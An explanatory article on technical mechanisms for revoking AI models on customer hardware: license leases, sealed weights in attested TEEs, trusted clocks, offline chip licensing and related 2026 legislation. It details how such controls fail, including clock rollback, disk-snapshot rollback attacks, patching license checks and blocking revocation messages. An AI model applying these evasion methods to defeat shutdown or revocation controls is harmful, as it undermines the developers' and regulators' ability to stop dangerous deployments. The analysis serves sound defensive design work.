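# Technical mechanisms for revoking AI models deployed on customer hardware

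## What does it mean to revoke a model running on a customer's hardware?

Revoking an AI model means ending a customer's practical ability to run a model that the developer previously allowed it to run. A developer that keeps the model in its own data centre and answers requests over the internet can do this by closing the customer's account. Some customers, however, want a self-hosted model, which runs on machines they own or control. A hospital may not let patient records leave the building, and a factory may need answers faster than a distant server can send them. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, customers with heavy use also want predictable bills and less dependence on paying per request. The developer may later want to revoke a self-hosted model because the customer has stopped paying or broken the terms of use, or because the model has turned out to be dangerous, but by then the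 model is on hardware in someone else's building.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compared AI software that runs on the user's machine with software that the user reaches through the cloud. Shevlane wrote that a time-limited license key could let a developer revoke a local copy, though probably less securely than a cloud service can, and that controlling local systems was in general "an uphill struggle". Some products need local control anyway, and Shevlane gave the example of the self-driving car, which cannot count on an internet connection.

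### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, says the largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive.

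Inference is arithmetic on the model's weights. Each layer multiplies a list of values *x* by a table of weights *W* and passes a function of the product *Wx* to the next layer. The processor needs the actual values in *W* to do this. Ordinary encryption replaces them with numbers that look random, and multiplying by those gives noise. So while the model runs, some part of the machine has to hold the weights in readable form, and anyone who can read that part can copy the model.

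Two cryptographic methods could let a customer use a model without seeing its weights, but both are slow. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it could not yet handle inference at the necessary scale and speed. In secure multi-party computation, the customer and the developer compute each answer together, while the customer keeps its input secret and the developer keeps its weights secret. The developer could then easily revoke the model by refusing to take part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading system for secure multi-party computation needs roughly five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) on a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a paragraph of 200 tokens would take nearly seventeen hours.

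Withholding another piece of the software is easier but less secure. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code for the final step of producing text, because its answers were often offensive. Shevlane recounts that users could find substitutes online. Withholding a piece prevents use only if nobody else can supply it, which is why revocation mechanisms mostly withhold a secret key.

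### Keys, signatures and trusted hardware

Encryption scrambles data so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk, and encryption in transit protects it as it crosses a network. Neither protects a model's weights while the processor is computing with them. Protection in use, which the industry sells as confidential computing, does this by keeping the working copy in memory that the processor encrypts or isolates from the rest of the machine. Allen and colleagues date the general release of this feature on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, to June 2024.

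A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. It is only as trustworthy as the authority that signed it, and it usually has an expiry date.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hides code and data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. It also disables the debugging tools an administrator could otherwise use to watch a program run. Remote attestation lets a remote party check what software the TEE has loaded. The hardware takes a short fingerprint of each software component as it loads and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret attestation key. The remote party verifies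 the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved.

Together, these parts make a sealed model, whose weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a TEE. In the design that NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes, the customer receives encrypted weights, its machine produces an attestation, and a key-release service sends the key only if the attestation passes. The host can then run the model but cannot read its weights. Allen and colleagues cite measured slowdowns of under 7% for a model with eight billion weights and close to zero for one with seventy billion. They also stress that TEEs defend against software attacks, and that today's server versions gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. This weakness matters more when customers host the model themselves, because they have physical access to the server, which a cloud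 company could deny them.

### Who controls the machine

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use to one published with its code and training data. The list is illustrative and has no entry for weights that a developer ships privately to one customer. Those private shipments matter most for revocation, and it helps to sort deployments by who controls the power, the network, the clock and the keys. The clock matters because some deployments use leases, which are permissions that lapse at a set time unless somebody renews them, and whoever can turn back the clock may be able to extend the lease.

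| Deployment | Power | Network | Clock | Keys to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer |
| Sealed model on customer hardware | Customer | Customer | Customer, unless the sealed software has a trusted source of time | Developer, until the key enters the TEE |
| Plain weights under license | Customer | Customer | Customer | None needed |
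| Open weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | None needed |

In a hosted service, the developer can also see how customers use the model and change it for all of them at once. A sealed model, such as Google's Gemini appliance, divides control between the developer and the customer. According to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the developer or a firm it appoints runs the service that checks attestations and releases keys. The operator on the customer's side runs the host, network and storage, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that this operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the model. The customer can therefore stop the model at any time, while the developer can only refuse to let it start. The developer also can't see prompts or answers, so it needs evidence from another source to revoke the model for misuse.

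NVIDIA also describes one of the arrangements that fall between hosted and sealed, in which the AI lab runs all the software on dedicated machines and the infrastructure owner cannot access the running workload. If these machines are on the customer's premises, the lab's administrators can stop a running model as long as the customer leaves the network connected.

When a developer licenses plain weights to a customer, its control over them rests on the license agreement. The weights may come with a program that checks for a valid license before running them, but the customer can load the same readable file into a different program. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and remedies, says that such agreements let developers vet users before granting access, but that in practice they often do little to prevent unauthorised use or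 distribution.

Open weights are at the far end of the range, where anyone may download the file. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such a release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can't do the reverse. Download sites can remove the file, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that existing copies remain and users can share them directly. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for responding to AI incidents, looks to companies that rent out computing power, which may still be able to turn off a copy running on their machines. No such company can turn off a copy on the customer's own hardware. Weights that leak from a licensed or sealed deployment are in the same position as weights the developer published on purpose.

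### Four meanings of "shutting down"

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of twenty ways to govern AI systems in use, describes four procedures for restricting or shutting down a hosted service: slowing a customer's requests, suspending the customer, retiring a version of the model after notice, and terminating the whole platform. These differ in how much access people lose and how many people lose it. A hosted model stops when the provider turns it off, but this can't be assumed for a model on a customer's hardware, where "shutting down" can refer to four different outcomes.

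Stopping new sessions means the model will not start again. A session is one continuous run, from loading the weights to closing the program. The developer of a sealed model can block the next session by refusing to release the key. But a server that is already running has the readable weights in its protected memory and may keep answering for months if nobody restarts it.

Stopping a running session requires either a person at the site to switch the machine off or a rule in the sealed software that makes it halt, for instance when a lease expires. The developer has to build in that rule before shipping the model.

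Destroying a copy means that no usable weights remain at the site. If the weights are encrypted, destroying every copy of the key is enough, because the remaining file is unreadable without it. If they are unencrypted, someone has to find and delete every file, including backups. The developer mostly has to trust the customer that no usable copy remains, because a well-hidden one can't be detected from outside.

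A developer can revoke a model legally by ending the customer's license. The model can still run, but a customer that keeps using it risks a lawsuit. A legal claim, unlike a withheld key, can also cover a copy that someone has moved off the customer's premises.

A deployment can be revoked in one sense but not in another. Suppose a hospital's license for a sealed model ends on a Friday and the developer stops releasing keys. From that day, further use is unlawful and no new session can start. But if the software has no rule that makes it halt, the server that has been running since spring still answers questions on Monday, and the encrypted file is still on the disk.

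### Three ways revocation can fail

Extraction means getting readable weights, or the keys that unlock them, out of a protected deployment. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which argues for a lock built into the network itself, warns that hardware protection cannot prevent misuse once a working copy has left the trusted platform. This holds regardless of the merits of that lock, because a key-release service cannot revoke weights that no longer need a key. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. That is mildly reassuring at best, since neither a thief nor a victim has much reason to publicize a theft.

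A model running offline cannot receive a revocation message. The machine may be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, or its connection may have failed. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the model should keep running without contact. Letting it run means that unplugging a network cable defeats revocation, but if it stops, a broken cable can take down a hospital's system during a shift.

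In a refusal, the customer knows the developer has revoked the model but does not cooperate. It blocks the developer's messages at its firewall, leaves the server running, keeps the files and turns inspectors away. Refusal can also look like an accident, because the developer cannot tell from its end whether someone unplugged a cable or a digger cut it.

### Four kinds of customer

How much these failures matter depends on who has the machine. An honest customer will switch the model off if asked by letter, so technical revocation mainly saves that customer trouble and gives both sides a record.

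A careless customer means no harm but forgets about copies of the model on a test server or in an old backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups can expose the weights even if they are well protected during inference. Expiring permissions help a lot here because they lapse even if nobody remembers the copies.

Some honest customers employ a rogue insider, such as an administrator who copies the weights to sell them. Sealed models suit this case well. The protections NVIDIA lists are aimed at people with privileged access to the machine, such as an administrator reading the model's memory or an attacker copying unencrypted weights from the disk. The insider also has to hide from colleagues, so they can't take a server apart.

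A hostile customer doesn't have to hide an attack from colleagues, because the organisation itself wants to keep the model. It also has the building, the hardware and as much time as it likes. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example) from what its design protects against. Ansari rates the off-switch as deployable today against ordinary users and cooperative operators, but rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. Seventeen are rated "inadequate" and three, including attested TEEs, "partial". These ratings are one researcher's judgement, with a second rater checking seven of the twenty mechanisms, and they draw on the documentation of commercial hosting companies. Self-hosting gives the operator more control over the machine, so there is little reason to expect better results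 there.

A customer can also change from one kind to another. Developers tend to revoke a model after something has gone wrong, such as an unpaid bill or an accusation of misuse. By then, a customer that was honest when it signed the contract may have lawyers and a strong wish to keep the model running. The developer has to choose its revocation mechanism before shipping the weights, when it cannot yet know which kind of customer it will face.

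## How do license servers and expiring keys work when the machine may be offline?

Software companies sold programs for customers' own computers long before anyone sold AI models, and a developer that ships weights can borrow their methods. In a basic license check, the program asks a license server for permission each time it starts:

1. The program sends the customer's account number, an identifier for the machine and a fresh random number.
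2. The server looks up the account. If the license is in force, the server signs a reply that repeats the machine identifier and the random number.
3. The program verifies the signature with a public key that came with it, and compares the random number with the one it sent. Without this comparison, the customer could record one approval and replay it for years.
4. If everything matches, the program loads the model. Otherwise it exits.

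If a model must check with a license server each time it starts, the developer can revoke it by closing the customer's account, which makes the next start fail. The model also fails to start if the server is down or the customer has lost its connection, so such a strict check is poorly suited to a hospital or a ship.

A floating license limits how many copies of a program run at once. If a company pays for twenty, its license server holds twenty permits, gives one to each copy that starts, and takes it back when the copy closes. Running copies also send regular signals so the server can reclaim the permit of one that has crashed. Customers often run this server on their own network, which lets the machines there work without the internet. The developer then controls only the license file it issued to that server, so it can't revoke anything unless the file has an end date. A customer could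 also clone the server and run the two on separate networks, which would allow forty copies.

A lease lets the software run a model for a fixed period without contacting the license server. For example, the software might receive a 30-day lease and request a new 30 days every week. If the lease runs out, the software may allow a grace period in which the model still works but the administrator gets a warning. The developer revokes the model by no longer renewing the lease. This doesn't require sending a message to the customer's machine, so a customer that blocks the developer at its firewall can use the model only until the lease and any grace period end.

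A hardware dongle is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that holds a secret key that never leaves it. The program sends the dongle a random number, and the dongle returns an answer that only a holder of the key could compute. This check works without a network and makes the license hard to copy. To revoke the license, however, the developer has to get the dongle back from the customer or have given it an end date in advance, and enforcing an end date requires a clock.

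### Why withholding a key is stronger than checking a license

In ordinary code, each of these checks ends with an instruction that jumps to one of two places, depending on whether the check passed. The customer can edit that instruction so that the program always continues, regardless of the result. This works even if the signature on the license is impossible to forge. Crackers have also built imitation license servers that approve every request.

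If the weights are encrypted, a customer who removes the license check still can't run the model without the decryption key. A typical key is 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possibilities. That is too many to try, so the customer has to obtain the key.

An "expiring key" is a decryption key with a time-limited permission, and some piece of software has to erase the key when the permission ends. Otherwise, the key will still decrypt the same file ten years later. If the software runs in ordinary memory, an administrator can copy the key on the first day and ignore the expiry. Encrypting the weights under a new key every month wouldn't help, since the customer could keep last month's file and its key.

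An expiring key works against an uncooperative customer only if the key stays somewhere the customer can't read it, such as a TEE that receives it from a key-release service after attestation. The software inside the TEE must check the lease at startup and while the model runs, and erase both the key and the decrypted weights when the lease ends.

### How long a revoked copy keeps running

Let *L* be the length of the lease, *r* the interval between renewals and *g* the grace period, all in days. Each renewal restarts the *L*-day lease.

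Suppose the developer decides to revoke the model just after a renewal. The lease still has *L* days to run, and the grace period follows. A revoked copy can therefore run for up to

*L* + *g*.

Now suppose the customer is honest and the license server breaks down. The worst moment is just before a renewal, when the last one is already *r* days old. The lease then has *L* − *r* days left, so the customer can survive an outage of at least

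*L* − *r*,

and the grace period adds another *g* days before the model stops.

If a lease lasts 30 days and is renewed weekly, with no grace period, a revoked copy can keep running for up to 30 days after revocation, and an honest customer can keep using the model for at least 23 days of an outage. A week of grace raises these figures to 37 and 30 days. A grace period therefore affects revocation in the same way as a longer lease with warnings at the end.

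| Lease *L* | Renewal *r* | Grace *g* | Revoked copy runs for up to | Honest customer survives at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 0 | 30 days | 23 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 7 days | 37 days | 30 days |
| 24 days | 1 day | 0 | 24 days | 23 days |
| 3 days | 1 day | 0 | 3 days | 2 days |

The last two columns always differ by exactly *r*. A machine that gets no reply can't distinguish between revocation, a server failure and an unplugged cable, so it has to treat them alike. Any time allowed for outages is therefore also time in which a revoked customer can keep using the model. Renewing more often is the only easy improvement. A developer that moves from weekly to daily renewal can cut the lease from 30 days to 24 and still promise 23 days of outage tolerance.

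The developer can revoke a model sooner if the customer's machine stays connected. If the server answers a renewal request with a signed refusal, the software can stop the model at once, so revocation takes at most *r* days. This limit holds for honest and careless customers, but a customer that deliberately disconnects the machine can keep running the model for the full *L* + *g* days.

Whether a 30-day lease is acceptable depends on why the developer wants to revoke the model. The delay hardly matters for an unpaid bill, but it is a long time if the model has turned out to help people make weapons. A three-day lease would shorten the delay, but it would also shut down a hospital's model over a long weekend if the license server failed on Friday.

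### Who keeps the time?

An offline lease expires on time only if the machine's clock is right. Ordinary software reads the date from the operating system, which the customer administers. A customer with a 30-day lease can set the clock back a month on day 29 and get another month. Running the clock at half speed stretches the lease to 60 days, and freezing it makes the lease permanent. Moving the software into a TEE doesn't solve this by itself, because a TEE protects the program's memory but may still get the time from the host.

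When the machine is online, the software can request a signed timestamp from the developer's server. It includes a random number in the request so that the customer can't substitute an old timestamp. The customer can delay the reply but can't change the date in it. Once the reply arrives, the software has to track the time itself until the next contact.

A secure clock would fill this gap. It sits in a tamper-resistant chip with its own battery, and the host can read it but not set it. Many servers already have a TPM, a small security chip with a clock that software can move forward but not back. But that clock doesn't advance while the machine is off, so a customer could make a lease last longer by switching the machine on only to use the model.

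Intel once offered a trusted clock to programs running in SGX, one of the first widely used TEEs. A separate management processor supplied the time. Intel later removed the service from its SGX software for Linux, which most servers run. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, October 2020) stated that TEEs provided no trusted source of time, so an adversary could easily manipulate the clock a lease relies on.

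T-Lease uses an untrusted timer and checks its readings. It combines SGX with TSX, an Intel feature that lets a program group instructions so that either all of them take effect or none do. An interruption cancels the group. Otherwise, the host could pause the program for a week after it reads the time, then let it act on the old reading. The design requires a processor with TSX, which Intel has since disabled on many of its processors.

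In later designs, such as Triad, groups of machines check each other's clocks. Each TEE in Triad reads a counter of processor ticks, and a thread inside the TEE measures how fast the counter advances. A remote time authority supplies the true time. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) explains that software that manages virtual machines on the host can shift the counter or change its apparent speed. On recent versions of SGX, the host can't alter the readings while the thread runs uninterrupted, but it can interrupt the thread for any length of time and adjust the counter to hide the gap. After an interruption, a Triad machine therefore marks its own time as tainted and requests the time from the other machines. The paper describes new attacks on this scheme, some of which grew stronger in its experiments when interruptions were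 rare.

A successor protocol, *TriHaRd* (2025), aims to resist such attacks. Its tests used three machines, including a malicious one that made its counter jump forward and delayed some messages to the time authority and the other two machines. These tests are too weak for revocation. A customer that hosts the model itself may own all three machines and the network between them, so there may be no honest machine to check the time against. The customer would also want to slow its clocks rather than make them jump forward, because a forward jump ends a lease early.

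Some newer server processors can prevent the host from altering a protected virtual machine's tick counter. This lets software inside the virtual machine reliably measure the length of a lease within one session. The counter doesn't provide the date, so after a restart the software has to get the time from an outside source or rely on data it saved earlier.

### Restoring an old copy of the machine

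A program that can't rely on the machine's clock might store the latest date the clock has shown and refuse to run if it later shows an earlier one. The customer can defeat this check by copying the whole disk on the first day of the lease, then restoring that copy a month later and setting the clock back to match. The check passes because restoring the disk also erases the program's record of the later date.

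This is called a rollback attack, and encryption doesn't prevent it because the restored file is genuine and validly signed, though old. *Treaty* (2022), a design for secure databases spread over several machines, describes the result as a "stale yet consistent snapshot". A fork attack starts two copies from the same saved state, so each can use up the same allowance. According to *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023), basic TEE protection doesn't cover either attack.

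The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If the file contains 41 and the counter is at 57, somebody has restored an old file, and the program stops. *Treaty* treats the hardware counters in SGX as a basic building block against rollback. However, Intel supplied these counters through the same service as the trusted clock, and removed both together from its Linux software.

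A sealed model can avoid the problem by saving nothing to disk. The TEE keeps the key and the lease only in working memory, so there is no old state to restore, and the software has to contact the key-release service again after every restart. But the model can then survive an outage of *L* − *r* days only if the machine stays on. If the power fails for a minute while the network is down, the model can't run until the connection returns. For an offline site, the developer has to either accept this risk or store state on a disk that the customer can copy.

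### Sites with no connection at all

At an air-gapped site, an employee can carry the renewal by hand. The sealed software displays a request containing its machine identifier and a random number. The employee takes this to a connected computer on paper or a memory stick, the developer signs a renewal code, and the employee carries it back. The formulas still apply, but *r* is now the interval between trips. With a trip every 90 days and a lease of 100 days, a revoked copy can run for 100 days, and an honest customer has only ten days to spare if a trip is delayed.

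Delivering four quarterly codes together in January saves three trips, but it amounts to a one-year lease because the developer can't recall codes that are already on site. The random number prevents advance delivery if the software makes a new request only after using up the previous code.

Another option is for the developer to limit use instead of time, by granting a number of tokens, requests or processor cycles and having the software stop when they run out. Freezing the clock doesn't extend this allowance, but a usage limit also doesn't fix the date on which the model stops. A customer that normally uses ten million tokens a day would use up an allowance of 300 million in 30 days. After a revocation, the customer could keep the model for its most valuable work, use one million tokens a day and make the allowance last 300 days. A usage counter also needs protection from rollback, because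 restoring an old copy of the disk would restore the spent allowance.

The developer can also replace the whole machine, for example once a year, then inspect the old one for tampering and confirm that the encrypted files have left the site. This is expensive and works only if the customer lets the technician in. The old machine still needs its own expiry date or usage limit, because otherwise a customer that refuses entry would still have a working model.

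The developer can't immediately revoke a model at an air-gapped site. It can only decline to send the next code or machine when one is due, and it set that date when it sent the last one.

### Licensing the chip instead of the model

Researchers have proposed putting the usage limit in the AI chip itself, an idea called offline licensing. They mainly want to prevent smuggling and dangerous training runs, so the license usually comes from a government and covers the chip, whatever model it runs. Kulp et al., at the RAND Corporation, and Aarne et al. both described the idea in January 2024. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) turned it into a specific design that existing chips might be able to adopt through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip.

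A license in Petrie's design is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. The paper's example grants 10^15 cycles, which last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, it checks for a license with its own identifier, a valid signature from the regulator and a serial number higher than any it has already used. It records the new serial number, adds the cycles to its meter and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and cannot resume computing without another valid license.

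Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them. Comparing readings from several clocks on one chip can also reveal tampering. For air-gapped sites, the regulator can accept lists of chip identifiers, by email if necessary, and send back licenses. To discourage stockpiling, the regulator can ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

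Rollback is again the hard part. If a chip records used licenses in ordinary flash memory, its owner can save the memory's contents, use a license, then restore the contents and use the license again. Petrie proposes recording licenses with eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use them to stop owners from reinstalling old firmware. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burned one fuse and the chip had a hundred, each license would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. A chip without secure memory could instead send the regulator a request containing a random number each time it started, but it could not restart without a reply.

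The design also doesn't store the meter's reading, so the owner loses whatever remains of the current license when the chip loses power. This inconveniences honest owners, but it means no one can restore a partly used allowance.

Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but argues that they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable for preventing a large training run but much weaker for revoking a model, because a customer that wants to keep one model running may need to break the lock on only one server. A chip license also disables the chip without affecting the weights, so a customer with readable weights can move them to a chip without the lock.

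Proposals from 2025 vary the scheme. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as temporary passwords for a set amount of work, which could be measured in operations or memory transfers. When the license ends, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. Petrie and others proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add a secure processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure so that the parties could update the rules after the chip had shipped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that chips require periodic authorization to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but says such measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

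### NVIDIA's objection and the law in 2026

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, rejected built-in off-switches in August 2025. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the statement after a Chinese regulator summoned the company. NVIDIA therefore had to reassure Chinese customers as well as argue with American lawmakers.

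In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues that a switch that can disable a chip is a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states would try to control. It notes that its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA accepts optional software under the user's control, such as remote wiping on a phone, but compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

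This is a good argument against a secret switch that responds to commands, but it applies only partly to offline licensing. Under Petrie's design, the manufacturer would have no remote switch for a hacker to steal, but a chip would stop working unless its owner kept obtaining licenses. The office that issues the licenses would be the single point of failure. An attacker who shut it down for long enough would stop every honest owner's chips, and one who stole its signing key could license smuggled chips. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of a group of regulators. One stolen key would then not be enough to issue a license, and the system could keep working with some of the regulators offline.

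Petrie notes that NVIDIA added restrictions on cryptocurrency mining to its chips in 2021, and thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler because the chip wouldn't have to identify what kind of work it was doing. This precedent addresses doubts about whether offline licensing is feasible more than doubts about whether it is safe.

The objection applies only weakly to a lease on a sealed model. The customer knows about the lease and agrees to it when it signs the contract. If the developer stops renewing the lease, the customer loses the model but can still use the chip for something else. NVIDIA's own design for sealed models already lets a developer refuse to release the key.

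American lawmakers have moved toward tracking chips rather than disabling them. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 and cleared committee on March 26, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, lists among the bill's features a rule that the required mechanisms must not affect how chips function.

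In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a more explicit version for the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. On-site audits, attestations from a trusted company or signals that reveal a chip's location would all qualify. But the section does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement.

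The industry has argued over even this milder approach. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him they could track chips. A trade association that includes NVIDIA had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. On November 30, however, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where chips are. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

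*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that location checks were affordable and would give investigators leads on smuggling, but had significant shortcomings. The checks also don't stop a chip from working if it turns up in the wrong place.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill but had not yet released the final text. If the final text resembles the June version, it will not give AI developers a way to disable their models. The June version does not apply to chips inside the United States, and its rules for exported chips concern their location, regardless of which models they run.

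## How can encrypted weights be unlocked only inside attested hardware?

With a sealed model, the decryption key and the software that enforces a lease both stay inside a TEE. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, last updated on June 1, 2026, for developers who want to ship proprietary models this way.

In the blueprint, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on part of a physical computer, called the host. A confidential VM runs inside a TEE, so the host's administrator can start and stop it but can't see inside. Suppose a hospital has bought a server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic, and wants to run a developer's model on it.

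### From delivery to the first answer

The developer first builds a disk image, a file that holds the software the VM will run. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server (the program that answers requests), the startup code, a program that handles attestation and little else. Remote login is disabled. The developer can include the encrypted weights in the image, place them on the hospital's storage or have the VM download them after it boots. The developer also writes a key-release policy, which specifies which software and hardware may receive the decryption key.

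NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes what happens next:

1. The developer signs the image and loads the decryption key and the policy into a key-management service.
2. The hospital's operator prepares the host, switches the GPUs into confidential mode and starts the VM from the developer's image. As the VM boots, the hardware records fingerprints of its software, including the operating system, the drivers and the inference server.
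3. A verifier sends the VM a fresh random number. The attestation program collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPUs, along with the software fingerprints, and ties it all to that number so that the hospital can't replay an old attestation.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the fingerprints of approved software and firmware. It rejects the VM if it finds, for example, unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a revoked certificate.
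5. The key-release service confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the VM over an encrypted channel.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory.
7. The inference server starts accepting requests from the hospital's staff.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also describes a version for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across groups of servers. The VM exchanges its evidence for a token, a short digital pass, and then presents the token to get the key. The service that checks the evidence can pass parts of it to NVIDIA or Intel for verification, so the developer may depend on the chip makers' services each time a customer starts the model.

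The software logs each decision about a key. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists the log's contents, including the VM's identity, the image version, the time and the reason for any refusal. A developer that receives these logs can tell which machines started the model and when. This helps it judge how many copies might still be running after it revokes a customer's access.

### Why the CPU and the GPU both have to attest

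The GPU does most of the computation, but its protection depends on the CPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's confidential mode works only with a confidential VM on the CPU, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU encrypts each VM's memory with a temporary key unique to that VM. The weights pass through this memory on their way from the disk to the GPU, so without the CPU's protection an administrator could copy them.

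If only the CPU attested, the hospital could attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights there. Intel says the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage data flowing between the two chips, so evidence from the GPU alone would not be enough either. Composite attestation avoids both problems by checking the chips together.

Each GPU signs its evidence with a secret attestation key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the factory burns this key into the chip and that no software, firmware or host system ever has access to it. Large models usually run across several GPUs, and NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 servers also encrypt the links between them in hardware.

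A matching fingerprint identifies the running software but doesn't rule out flaws in it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes vulnerable inference code inside the VM. The developer must also trust components it can't inspect. CENSUS, a security company, assessed confidential VMs with H100 GPUs in *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* and found that the attestation worked as intended but covered some firmware whose source code was not available. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) reports that most parts of NVIDIA's GPU protection are closed, either built into the chip or released only as compiled programs.

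### Where the developer can revoke the model

Revocation can act at several points in this process:

| Action | Who can take it | When it takes effect | Does it stop a running session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the next key release | Whoever controls the key-release policy | When the VM next starts | No |
| Rejecting a software version | Whoever controls the list of approved fingerprints | At the next attestation | Not by itself |
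| Revoking a device certificate | The chip's manufacturer | At the next attestation that uses current revocation data | Not by itself |
| Checking a lease inside the sealed software | The developer, before shipping | When the lease ends | Yes |

Refusing to release a key is the simplest of these. The key-release service checks who is requesting the key, so the developer can refuse one hospital and continue to serve the rest. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the developer disables a model's key. Decryption should then fail during boot or startup, and the service shouldn't run. The operating instructions also cover an emergency shutdown of key release, which a developer might use after discovering that a model is dangerous.

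If the developer finds a flaw in an old inference server, for example, it can reject that version by removing the image's fingerprint from the approved list. The hospital may still have the old image on a disk, but the key-release service will no longer give it the key. To replace a model, the developer similarly approves a new image and key and sets the policy so that the old key is no longer available.

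The fingerprint check also limits what the hospital's own staff can do in an emergency. They can restart or replace a broken VM, but if they change any part covered by the fingerprint, key release stops until the developer's side has reviewed and approved the new version. This prevents an administrator from using a repair to see the weights.

Revoking a device certificate affects the chip rather than a single model. The manufacturer withdraws the certificate for the chip's attestation key, usually because of a security problem. Every developer whose verifier checks for revoked certificates will then reject the chip. This makes it a poor way to deal with a customer who hasn't paid for one model, since it would also block other companies' sealed models on the same machine.

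### When the key service is in the customer's building

If the developer runs the key-release service in its own data centre, a disconnected server can't restart the model.

In NVIDIA's flow, the developer instead loads the key and the policy into an on-premises key manager. The model can then restart during an internet outage, but the developer has to send any revocation to a machine inside the hospital's network. If the hospital blocks the message, the key manager will keep releasing the key under the old policy. A local server for floating licenses has the same weakness.

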